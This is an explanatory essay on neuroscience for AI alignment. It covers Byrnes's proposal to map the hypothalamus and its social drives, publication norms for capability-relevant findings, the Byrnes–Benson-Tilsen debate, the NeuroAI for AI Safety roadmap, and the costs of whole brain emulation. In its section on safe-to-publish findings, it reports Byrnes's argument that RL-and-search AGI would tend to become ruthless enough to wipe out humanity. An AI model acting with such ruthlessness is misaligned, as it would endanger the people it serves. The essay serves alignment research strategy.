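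His first reason is that a map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned. In machine learning terms, it lists the parameters of a trained network and gives only indirect evidence about the procedure that set them. A map also shows the layout of the circuits, which might give an AI designer ideas, but Byrnes replies that neuroscientists have already described that layout in a vast number of papers, and that small laboratories measured most of the relevant details long ago. He prefers that a bigger map would add little about how the cortex learns.

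The hypothalamus is different because, according to Byrnes, its wiring is largely innate, so a map of it would show its design directly. Researchers have studied its hunger circuits thoroughly because they are relevant to obesity, but have neglected many of its other circuits.

In 2026 Byrnes roughly estimated that the Steering Subsystem contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. He also estimated that researchers carefully study about ten of these groups each year, with the work typically done by a graduate student in one of the few laboratories that specialise in it. At that rate, studying every group would take 200 years if there are 2,000 groups, 300 years if there are 3,000, and 500 years if there are 5,000.

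Alignment researchers wouldn't need to study every group, since many presumably handle things like body temperature. If only one group in twenty mattered for social drives, studying the relevant 150 would take fifteen years at the present pace, but researchers would first have to know which 150 they were. Byrnes wants connectomics partly to help them choose. The slow laboratory studies could then concentrate on the most important cells.

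Researchers would still have to interpret a map and run experiments to find out which cells make people compassionate. They would learn more if the map also recorded which chemical signals each neuron sends and receives. They would also need human data, because Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

The human data may not arrive before AGI. In 2023 Byrnes hoped for complete human connectomes in the 2030s if all went well. By 2026 he suggested about 2040 for a bare-bones version, or 2050 or later with less money. Researchers would then need years to interpret it. In 2025 he estimated that AGI was 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050. He answers that slow projects have to start early, and that people working on alignment decades from now would want the data too. A map of only the human hypothalamus and brainstem should be quicker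 to make, and it would leave out the cortex.

### Which findings are safe to publish?

Alignment researchers sometimes justify publishing a discovery by saying that alignment will require it. Byrnes has complained for years that they forget to ask whether building AGI requires it too. If AGI does require the discovery, somebody is bound to publish it before AGI arrives, and publishing it now mainly brings AGI closer. If AGI doesn't require it, AGI could arrive before anyone makes the discovery, so somebody has to pursue it on purpose.

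He applies this test to AI systems that choose actions by reinforcement learning and search. Their builders need an algorithm that learns and plans, and a reward function for it to pursue. Nobody can build such an AGI without the algorithm, so by his test research on it should come later. Byrnes also thinks the algorithm is dangerous in itself. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he argues that such systems, if they worked at all, would tend to become ruthless enough to wipe out humanity given the chance.

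Research on reward functions that make an AGI care about people passes the test, because a company could build a very capable AGI without such a function. Byrnes thinks this is why almost everyone working on these algorithms ignores the problem of designing one, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he asks researchers to take it up. A companion post, *Reward Function Design*, suggests starting with human social instincts, which seem to prove that rewards can produce agents that aren't ruthless. Research on the social circuits of the hypothalamus passes the test for the same reason.

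The test favours research on rewards only if those rewards make a system care about others. Byrnes accepts that curiosity is part of intelligence, so a better curiosity reward would help people build AGI, and research on it belongs with research on the learning algorithm. LLM developers also work heavily on rewards for correct answers and finished tasks, which is capability research by the same standard.

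The test can also be wrong about timing. Safety researchers might need years to study a discovery before AGI arrives, so they would benefit from having it early even if someone else would eventually have made it. They could share it privately, but only with a few people and with some risk of a leak. For the cortex, Byrnes replies that researchers already know enough about the brain's algorithms to work on alignment, and that learning the remaining details would hardly help.

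### Can anyone tell which research will help?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone can apply such distinctions reliably. In his 2026 post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he argues that attempts to simulate a whole human brain would give AI developers dangerous partial results. Byrnes mostly agreed about projects with this goal, but in the comments he objected to judging research by broad category. They then argued about connectomics and how much risk is acceptable in alignment research generally.

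Benson-Tilsen strongly opposes almost anything that advances AI capability more than negligibly. He doesn't oppose all neuroscience, and he likes work that might lead to ways of raising human intelligence, but he wants to preserve what he calls the "security-through-obscurity" of the brain's algorithms. Researchers have often said they were accepting a little acceleration in return for a lot of safety, and he thinks the results have been bad. Funders also couldn't identify the harmful projects in advance. He compares the situation to a used-car lot that probably has a good car in it somewhere, and says a buyer who can't tell which one it is should shop elsewhere.

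Byrnes agrees that the record is bad but calls this an overreaction. He compares it to dismissing every warning of catastrophe because earlier warnings proved false. He thinks the weight given to the harm of bringing AGI closer should be "high but not infinite", and that someone has to examine the argument for each project. He pointed out that Benson-Tilsen had co-written a well-known alignment paper on logical induction that would fail a standard of zero risk. Benson-Tilsen agreed and said the paper probably shouldn't have been published.

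They also disagree about how much delay is possible. Byrnes argues that delaying AGI indefinitely would require shutting down AI-related basic research everywhere on Earth. He says that no country stops basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheaper, and that when the United States tried to control exports of an algorithm, the controls failed in practice and a court struck them down. Benson-Tilsen accepts that delay can't last forever, but he thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could still delay AGI significantly by making people afraid to share their ideas and guilty about having worked on them. Nielsen partly supports this view, since he thinks public opposition probably stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without an outright ban.

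To illustrate the trade-off, Benson-Tilsen said he wouldn't shorten a thirty-year pause to twenty-eight years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment, though he warned that his numbers might be unfair to Byrnes. He thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over twenty years away, while Byrnes puts the chance of that at somewhat below 50%. Recent progress in LLMs makes even Byrnes's estimate look high. If AGI is only a few years away, there is no thirty-year pause to protect unless governments create one, but the human connectome Byrnes wants won't be ready in time either.

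Benson-Tilsen agrees that reward design is probably safe to work on, but he expects it to fail, partly because it is safe. He argues that research that avoids the central questions about intelligence won't explain what values are or whether a mind will keep them as it comes to understand and change itself. Byrnes thinks this standard is too high. He notes that people leave the world to each new generation without proving that its values will stay fixed, and he would be content with an AGI whose dispositions were as good as those of decent people. Benson-Tilsen replies that people can trust their successors to roughly share their values because those successors are human, but they have no such assurance about a newly designed mind.

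This is a serious problem for Byrnes's division of research. Researchers may not be able to say what a social reward does to a mind without knowing a good deal about how that mind learns. If so, they can't finish the work on drives without also studying the cortex, and the very long gap he wants may be impossible. They could still start with the drives, which they know much less about.

### Capability research presented as safety work

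Byrnes has his own reasons to distrust researchers' claims about safety. He says almost everyone he can think of who is looking for a more powerful successor to LLMs already describes the work in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He believes most of them are sincere, and compares them to environmentalists who harm the environment by opposing nuclear power and renewable energy projects. He expects them to persuade colleagues and regulators as thoroughly as they have persuaded themselves.

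This also makes a public campaign against LLMs risky, because researchers working on other kinds of AI can say they dislike LLMs too, and so turn opposition to one dangerous technology into support for another. McCaleb's claim that designs based on biological intelligence should be more naturally aligned needs checking. So does Byrnes's claim that connectomics will help alignment much more than capability, although he at least says what the research would find and who could use it.

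### The case for going faster

Dileep George, who now leads Astera's AGI effort, agrees with Byrnes that the cortex's learning algorithm may be the key to AGI, and his goal is to find it. In a podcast interview, he suggested that AGI will develop gradually, so people will notice problems and adapt. In response, Byrnes asked him to work on AGI's motives before returning to the cortex. He argued that hardly anyone will pay attention to a new kind of algorithm while it performs worse than LLMs, and that it could become dangerous a couple of years after its first impressive results, or immediately. Investors have since put large sums into brain-inspired AI, so the work is less obscure, but their attention is more likely to speed it up than to make it safer.

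Delay would also postpone benefits. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a brain-emulation researcher writes that an accurate digital brain would have "enormous real-world value". The researcher entered the field mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but has become less sure that emulation will do so because AI is moving so fast, and now thinks the other benefits may be even greater. Zador and his colleagues also cite better robots and AI that uses far less energy. Byrnes's proposal would sacrifice only some of these benefits. Much medical research on the cortex, such as work on strokes and epilepsy, doesn't require anyone to publish the cortex's learning algorithm, and a better understanding of the hypothalamus could itself help patients. The proposal would mainly hurt people who want to turn the algorithm into products, and everyone who would have benefited from those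 products sooner.

Another objection is that nobody can predict which technologies will be protective. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, partly because it might help people defend themselves against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count superintelligence as protective. He also gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but could tempt its owner to strike first. In his experience, well-informed people often think the answer in such cases is obvious but disagree about what it is. He recommends repeated, independent assessments instead of a permanent list of good and bad technologies.

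Benson-Tilsen is similarly uncertain and concludes that researchers should hold back nearly everything, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour going faster. The deciding factor is how bad each mistake would be. If researchers wrongly delay a discovery, people lose years of its benefits, and some may die, but researchers can still make the discovery later. If Byrnes is right about the danger, they could not take back an algorithm that let someone build an uncontrollable AGI.

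The strongest practical objection is that rivals will carry on anyway. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post argued that leaks from brain research hardly matter, because a complete ban on AI research would make them irrelevant, and without one AI companies will build superintelligence anyway. Benson-Tilsen answered that leaks would still matter under a ban, because theoretical work that needs little computing power is hard to track and new algorithms would gradually weaken the ban. Without a ban, a neuroscientist who avoids studying the cortex gives up a promising career and may delay AGI very little, since Flourish and others are hiring people to do the same work. But one who moves to the hypothalamus can make progress on social drives whatever Flourish does.

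## Can brain data or brain emulation make AI safer?

Byrnes wants researchers to study social drives for safety reasons. Some of the neuroscientists who called for NeuroAI in 2023 have since claimed more broadly that many kinds of brain research could make AI safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long technical roadmap, assesses seven proposals. Adam Marblestone and Andreas Tolias co-wrote both the 2023 call and the roadmap, and Zador became a co-author of the roadmap in its April 2025 revision.

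"NeuroAI for AI Safety" starts from the premise that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they mostly cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without causing disasters and cooperate. It attributes these abilities partly to the brain's architecture. It concedes that people also wage war and favour their own group, so it recommends copying selected properties and not the whole mind. This assumes that researchers can separate the good properties from the bad. Human cooperation also developed among individuals of roughly equal strength, and people with unchecked power have often behaved much worse.

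Mineault and colleagues divide safety into three parts, following a 2018 framework from DeepMind. Specification means getting a system to do what people mean, not just what they say. Robustness means the system responds safely to unexpected inputs, and assurance means people can check whether it is working as intended. Proposals labelled "simulation" aim to reproduce a mind along with all its safety properties.

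| Proposal | Mechanism | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Train a network to predict how neurons respond to images or sounds, find out what makes its representations robust, and build that into AI | Robustness |
| Build embodied digital twins | Train a model on brain activity and behaviour, then let it control a virtual body | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain neuron by neuron from its wiring and physiology | Simulation |
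| Develop better cognitive architectures | Learn from human behaviour on many tasks, and express the result as separate modules that people can inspect | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Push a model's internal activity towards that of people doing the same task | Specification, robustness |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what the brain's learning and reward systems optimise, and give AI the desirable parts | Specification |
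| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study artificial networks with tools developed for real neurons | Assurance |

Zador contributed an eighth proposal in the revision. He would train agents through stages that mirror evolution, from basic movement to social life and language, and pass what they learn to the next generation through a compressed "genome". He calls the goal "AI domestication", because domestic animals share social and emotional circuitry with people. But wolves have much the same circuitry as dogs, which are tame because people bred them for tameness. A curriculum that rewards competence wouldn't necessarily make agents tame either.

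### Learning to see from animals

The first proposal has some of the best experimental support. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a network that recognised the original give a confident wrong answer. Mineault and colleagues show a picture of a chihuahua that a network labels as a microwave. Such adversarial images hardly affect people, so several teams have tried to transfer this robustness from animal brains to networks.

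The usual method is to record an animal's neurons while it looks at pictures, then train a network with two objectives at once:

L = L(labels) + λ · L(brain)

The first term penalises the network for naming a picture wrongly. The second penalises differences between its internal activity and the animal's, and λ sets how much those differences count. A common way to measure these differences is to compare pairs of pictures. If two pictures produce similar responses in the animal, they should produce similar activity in the network.

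One team used recordings from about 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex and 5,100 greyscale pictures. Their network was 22.5% more accurate than an ordinary one on pictures with added random noise, which is an easier test than a deliberate attack. Another team used recordings from only 188 neurons in a later stage of the macaque visual system. Against deliberate attacks, their network gained 13–21% on pictures like those in the recordings and 10–11% on a different collection. The largest gain, 37%, came from a network whose first stage imitated macaque visual cortex.

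These animals saw only ordinary pictures, and nobody has a good theory of why their responses help against altered ones. Mineault and colleagues investigated this with a simulation that used a robust artificial network, the "teacher", in place of the brain. They trained some student networks on the correct labels alone and others on the labels plus the teacher's internal activity. With the smallest training set, the students trained on labels alone got 45% of altered examples right, while those also trained on the teacher's activity got 62%.

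Developers already have a more direct defence, adversarial training, in which they attack a network during training and teach it the right answers. This reached 68% in the same simulation, and adding the teacher's activity gained at most one further percentage point. Even one point is useful, because gaining it through adversarial training alone can require about twice the computing power. But in a second simulation the benefit shrank and then disappeared as the teacher's activity was made noisier, and real brain recordings are noisy. Most of the published experiments also compared their networks with undefended ones, so their large gains don't show that brain data works better than the defences developers already use.

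A digital twin, a network trained to predict an animal's neural responses, might filter out the noise. For the visual areas studied so far, its accuracy follows a simple curve:

share of predictable response explained = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*)

Here *t* is recording time, *a* and *c* are constants fitted to each area, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Mineault and colleagues use this curve to estimate that explaining 80% would take 3 hours of recording in the first visual area of a macaque, 8 hours in the same area of a mouse and 26 hours in a later macaque area. Pooling data from several animals reduces the recording needed from a new one. A model trained on eight mice needed 16 minutes of data from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

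These are best-case figures, because the test pictures resembled the training pictures. A twin that fails on unfamiliar pictures can't teach another network to handle them. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on NeuroAI Multimodal Intelligence @ AAAI 2026* (2026) tests for this weakness by giving visual-cortex twins altered pictures outside their training range.

### From speech to moral judgement

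Fine-tuning on brain data has also improved models outside vision. Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three families of speech models, Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, on brain scans of people listening to stories. The models relied less on low-level sound features and became consistently better at tasks that depend on meaning, including speech recognition.

Researchers call this an improvement in "alignment" with the brain, by which they mean resemblance to brain activity, not having the aims a designer intends. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds such work, writes that neuroscience-informed models "already show benefits for robustness and alignment". The experiments support the claim about robustness, within the limits above, but they support the claim about alignment only if it means resemblance to brain activity.

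One team tested something closer to an AI's aims. They fine-tuned LLMs on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suggest the team may have had too little data, but say nobody has yet clearly shown that fine-tuning on brain data helps in a way directly relevant to AI safety. So there is no good evidence that the gains in small vision networks and speech models carry over to today's large models.

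Brain data also has a cheaper alternative in behavioural data. Speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, and many other kinds of behaviour convey about 10. The best brain implants for decoding speech reach about 13 bits per second, and brain scanners about 7. Developers can collect behavioural data from thousands of people online, while each hour in a scanner is expensive. Brain data is therefore most likely to be worth its cost where behaviour is uninformative or misleading, such as when somebody hides an intention or can't explain an intuition.

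The proposal to infer the brain's loss functions is closest to Byrnes's interest in social rewards, and it might do more for alignment than better vision would. The usual method is to train networks on different objectives and see which one's activity best matches a brain's. But very different objectives can match equally well. Networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of English speakers who knew no other language. Scores on a leading benchmark for similarity to the visual brain have barely moved in six years. This method can't yet identify what the visual system optimises, so it is unlikely to find the reward behind compassion soon, and studying the hypothalamus directly looks more promising.

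### Does the roadmap avoid speeding up AI?

Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that help safety "while not drastically increasing capability", and they warn that some ways of copying the brain could increase risk. But they don't treat this preference as a limit, and several of their proposals would clearly make AI more capable. Zador's curriculum is meant to produce autonomous agents that explore and pursue several goals at once. In the section on cognitive architectures, they look forward to systems "qualitatively safer and more capable" than today's. Embodied digital twins are partly an alternative route to highly capable AI.

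Even robust vision helps an AI do whatever it is trying to do, including things its designers didn't intend. But cars and medical devices need robust vision, and it probably does little to bring AGI closer, so this isn't a reason to avoid it. There is a stronger case that the work on interpretability and social rewards favours safety over capability.

### Emulating people first

Whole brain emulation, the most ambitious way to use brain data, means simulating a particular person's brain accurately enough that the simulation thinks and acts as that person would. If it worked, developers wouldn't have to write a reward function for values such as kindness, because the emulated person would already have human values. A project could emulate a trustworthy alignment researcher and run copies faster than a living brain. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue on one such proposal,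 the organiser presents this as a third option besides slowing AI down and making alignment researchers more productive.

Emulation wouldn't remove the need to solve alignment. Anna Salamon argues in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, joint work with Carl Shulman, that a world with emulations would not be stable, though it may help people build safe AI. Emulated researchers would have to finish that work before someone else built an unsafe system.

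Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives three reasons why emulation might be safer than other routes. People have long experience of human minds, so they could understand an emulated one. The emulated mind would also inherit human motives. And because emulation needs huge investments in scanning equipment, others would notice it in advance. Mineault and colleagues question each reason. A mind running much faster than ours might be hard to understand, human motives include aggression and the desire for power, and rough simulations could speed up work on better ones. But they argue that an emulation need only be safer than the alternatives, which is a fair standard if those alternatives are as dangerous as Byrnes believes.

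Bostrom also worried that a push for emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first. Developers would learn enough about the brain to borrow its methods before they knew enough to emulate a person, and he thought the resulting AI might be especially unsafe.

### The partial-emulation argument

In 2026 Benson-Tilsen turned this worry into a general argument against research aimed at whole brain emulation. An emulation has to reproduce many processes, from millisecond electrical signals to changes in gene activity that last hours or days. Some are much easier to measure and model than others, so researchers will be able to reproduce parts of what makes a brain intelligent long before they can reproduce all of it. Even an accurate long-term model of one neuron would count as a partial emulation, as would the knowledge needed to build it.

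He then argues that if the partial results aren't powerful, the project is still far from its goal, and if they are, AI companies will probably use them. He thinks that a finished emulation would be worth its considerable risks, but that solving 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects would end in that range.

Suppose a project has probability *p* of reaching a whole emulation in time to help, which would bring benefit *B*, and otherwise stops partway and does harm *C*. Roughly, the project is worthwhile only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If *B* and *C* are equal, *p* has to exceed one half, which would be remarkable for any project now under way.

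A team that can't measure some part of the brain may train a network to replace it, but it is easier to train a network that performs well than one that works the way the human part does. The resulting emulation may be capable without having human values, which the argument for its safety depends on.

The argument would fail if a team could go straight from a scan to a working emulation of a person without learning anything useful. Benson-Tilsen considers this implausible, since a team able to copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex. The argument would also fail if one project could keep all its partial results secret, but the work would take many people many years. An emulation that reproduced only fast electrical activity and never learned would reveal less about the brain's learning algorithm, but Benson-Tilsen replies that it would be accurate for perhaps a minute and about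 as useful as an LLM.

Two other exceptions depend on what AI developers already have. Benson-Tilsen accepts that an emulation project would have little left to reveal if Flourish or another company had already found the brain's dangerous algorithms. Partial emulations would also be of little use to developers if LLMs reached AGI first. That outcome has become more likely, which makes the argument less urgent. But it would also remove the main reason for attempting emulation, which was to achieve it before AGI.

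A user of the forum LessWrong estimated the acceleration in an April 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026). The memo assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2%, or 0.8 days for each year until AGI. This estimate is reasonable for an average grant but less informative about a project that comes close to succeeding, which is the case that worries Benson-Tilsen. He says neuroscience has contributed little so far because it hasn't yet got very far.

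### How soon, and at what price?

To emulate a person, a team needs a scan of the brain and the rules by which its neurons respond and change. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections, and scanning it at the necessary resolution destroys it. djbinder estimates that scanning one human brain with the electron microscopes now used for mouse brains would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. Faster optical methods might reduce the cost to about $4 billion.

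Cost estimates also vary widely with how much checking people must do by hand. Extrapolating from a plan for the mouse, Mineault and colleagues estimate that mapping the human brain's wiring with electron microscopy would cost $20–59 trillion, mostly to pay people to correct the software's tracing of neurons. They think labelling each neuron with its own molecular barcode could bring the cost below $1 billion within ten years, if it removes the need for that work.

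The rules that govern how neurons behave are harder to work out than the wiring. Biologists have known the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986. As of 2026 the most advanced simulation of a whole animal, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's basic movements but cannot learn. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends starting with small animals and using them to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. It says that recording individual cells throughout a human brain will probably never be possible, so a human model would have to rely heavily on data from animals.

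Small errors in the rules could matter a lot. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all change how people learn or feel by altering brain chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might resemble the original person but be, as djbinder puts it, "effectively drunk or insane", which would be a serious defect if that person was chosen for good judgement.

Max Schons, writing for Asimov Press alongside the 2025 report, estimated that the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and the first human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. Both estimates depend on first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons. He said costs could easily be ten times higher and a human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The NeuroAI workshop's estimate of twenty years for a working model of the human brain gives about the same date. Neither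 estimate is for a faithful copy of a particular person that can keep learning, which the safety plan requires.

Running the copy would also be expensive, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour by the memo's estimate. An emulation has to hold the state of all its connections in memory, which takes about 3.5 petabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so an emulation would need about 44,000 of them at about $2 an hour each. The $20,000 figure assumes that researchers could discard many weak connections. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations at the memo's central estimate, and each would think at most about five times as fast as a person.

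These figures are rough. The author says the ideas are their own but that they worked with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations. Chips will get cheaper, and researchers may find simpler neuron models that work as well. But even if the cost fell a hundredfold, to $200–$800 an hour, an emulated researcher would cost at least as much as a senior human one, at the memo's figure of $200 an hour.

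Timing is a bigger obstacle than price. djbinder argues that even if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over the research, a human emulation would probably take at least another year, because growing test neurons, checking the method on mice and preparing tissue all take time. Unless governments stopped AGI development for years, emulated researchers would arrive after the decisions they were meant to improve. djbinder estimates a 1% chance that emulations are useful and countries also agree to such a pause. That number is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value.

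The Foresight Institute is also inviting proposals for "lo-fi" emulations, which would capture some functions of human thought without copying every neuron. These could arrive much sooner than full emulations. But they would learn to imitate people from recordings and behaviour, so nobody could assume they had human values. Their makers would have to test whether they still resemble people in unfamiliar situations, as LLM developers already must with their models.
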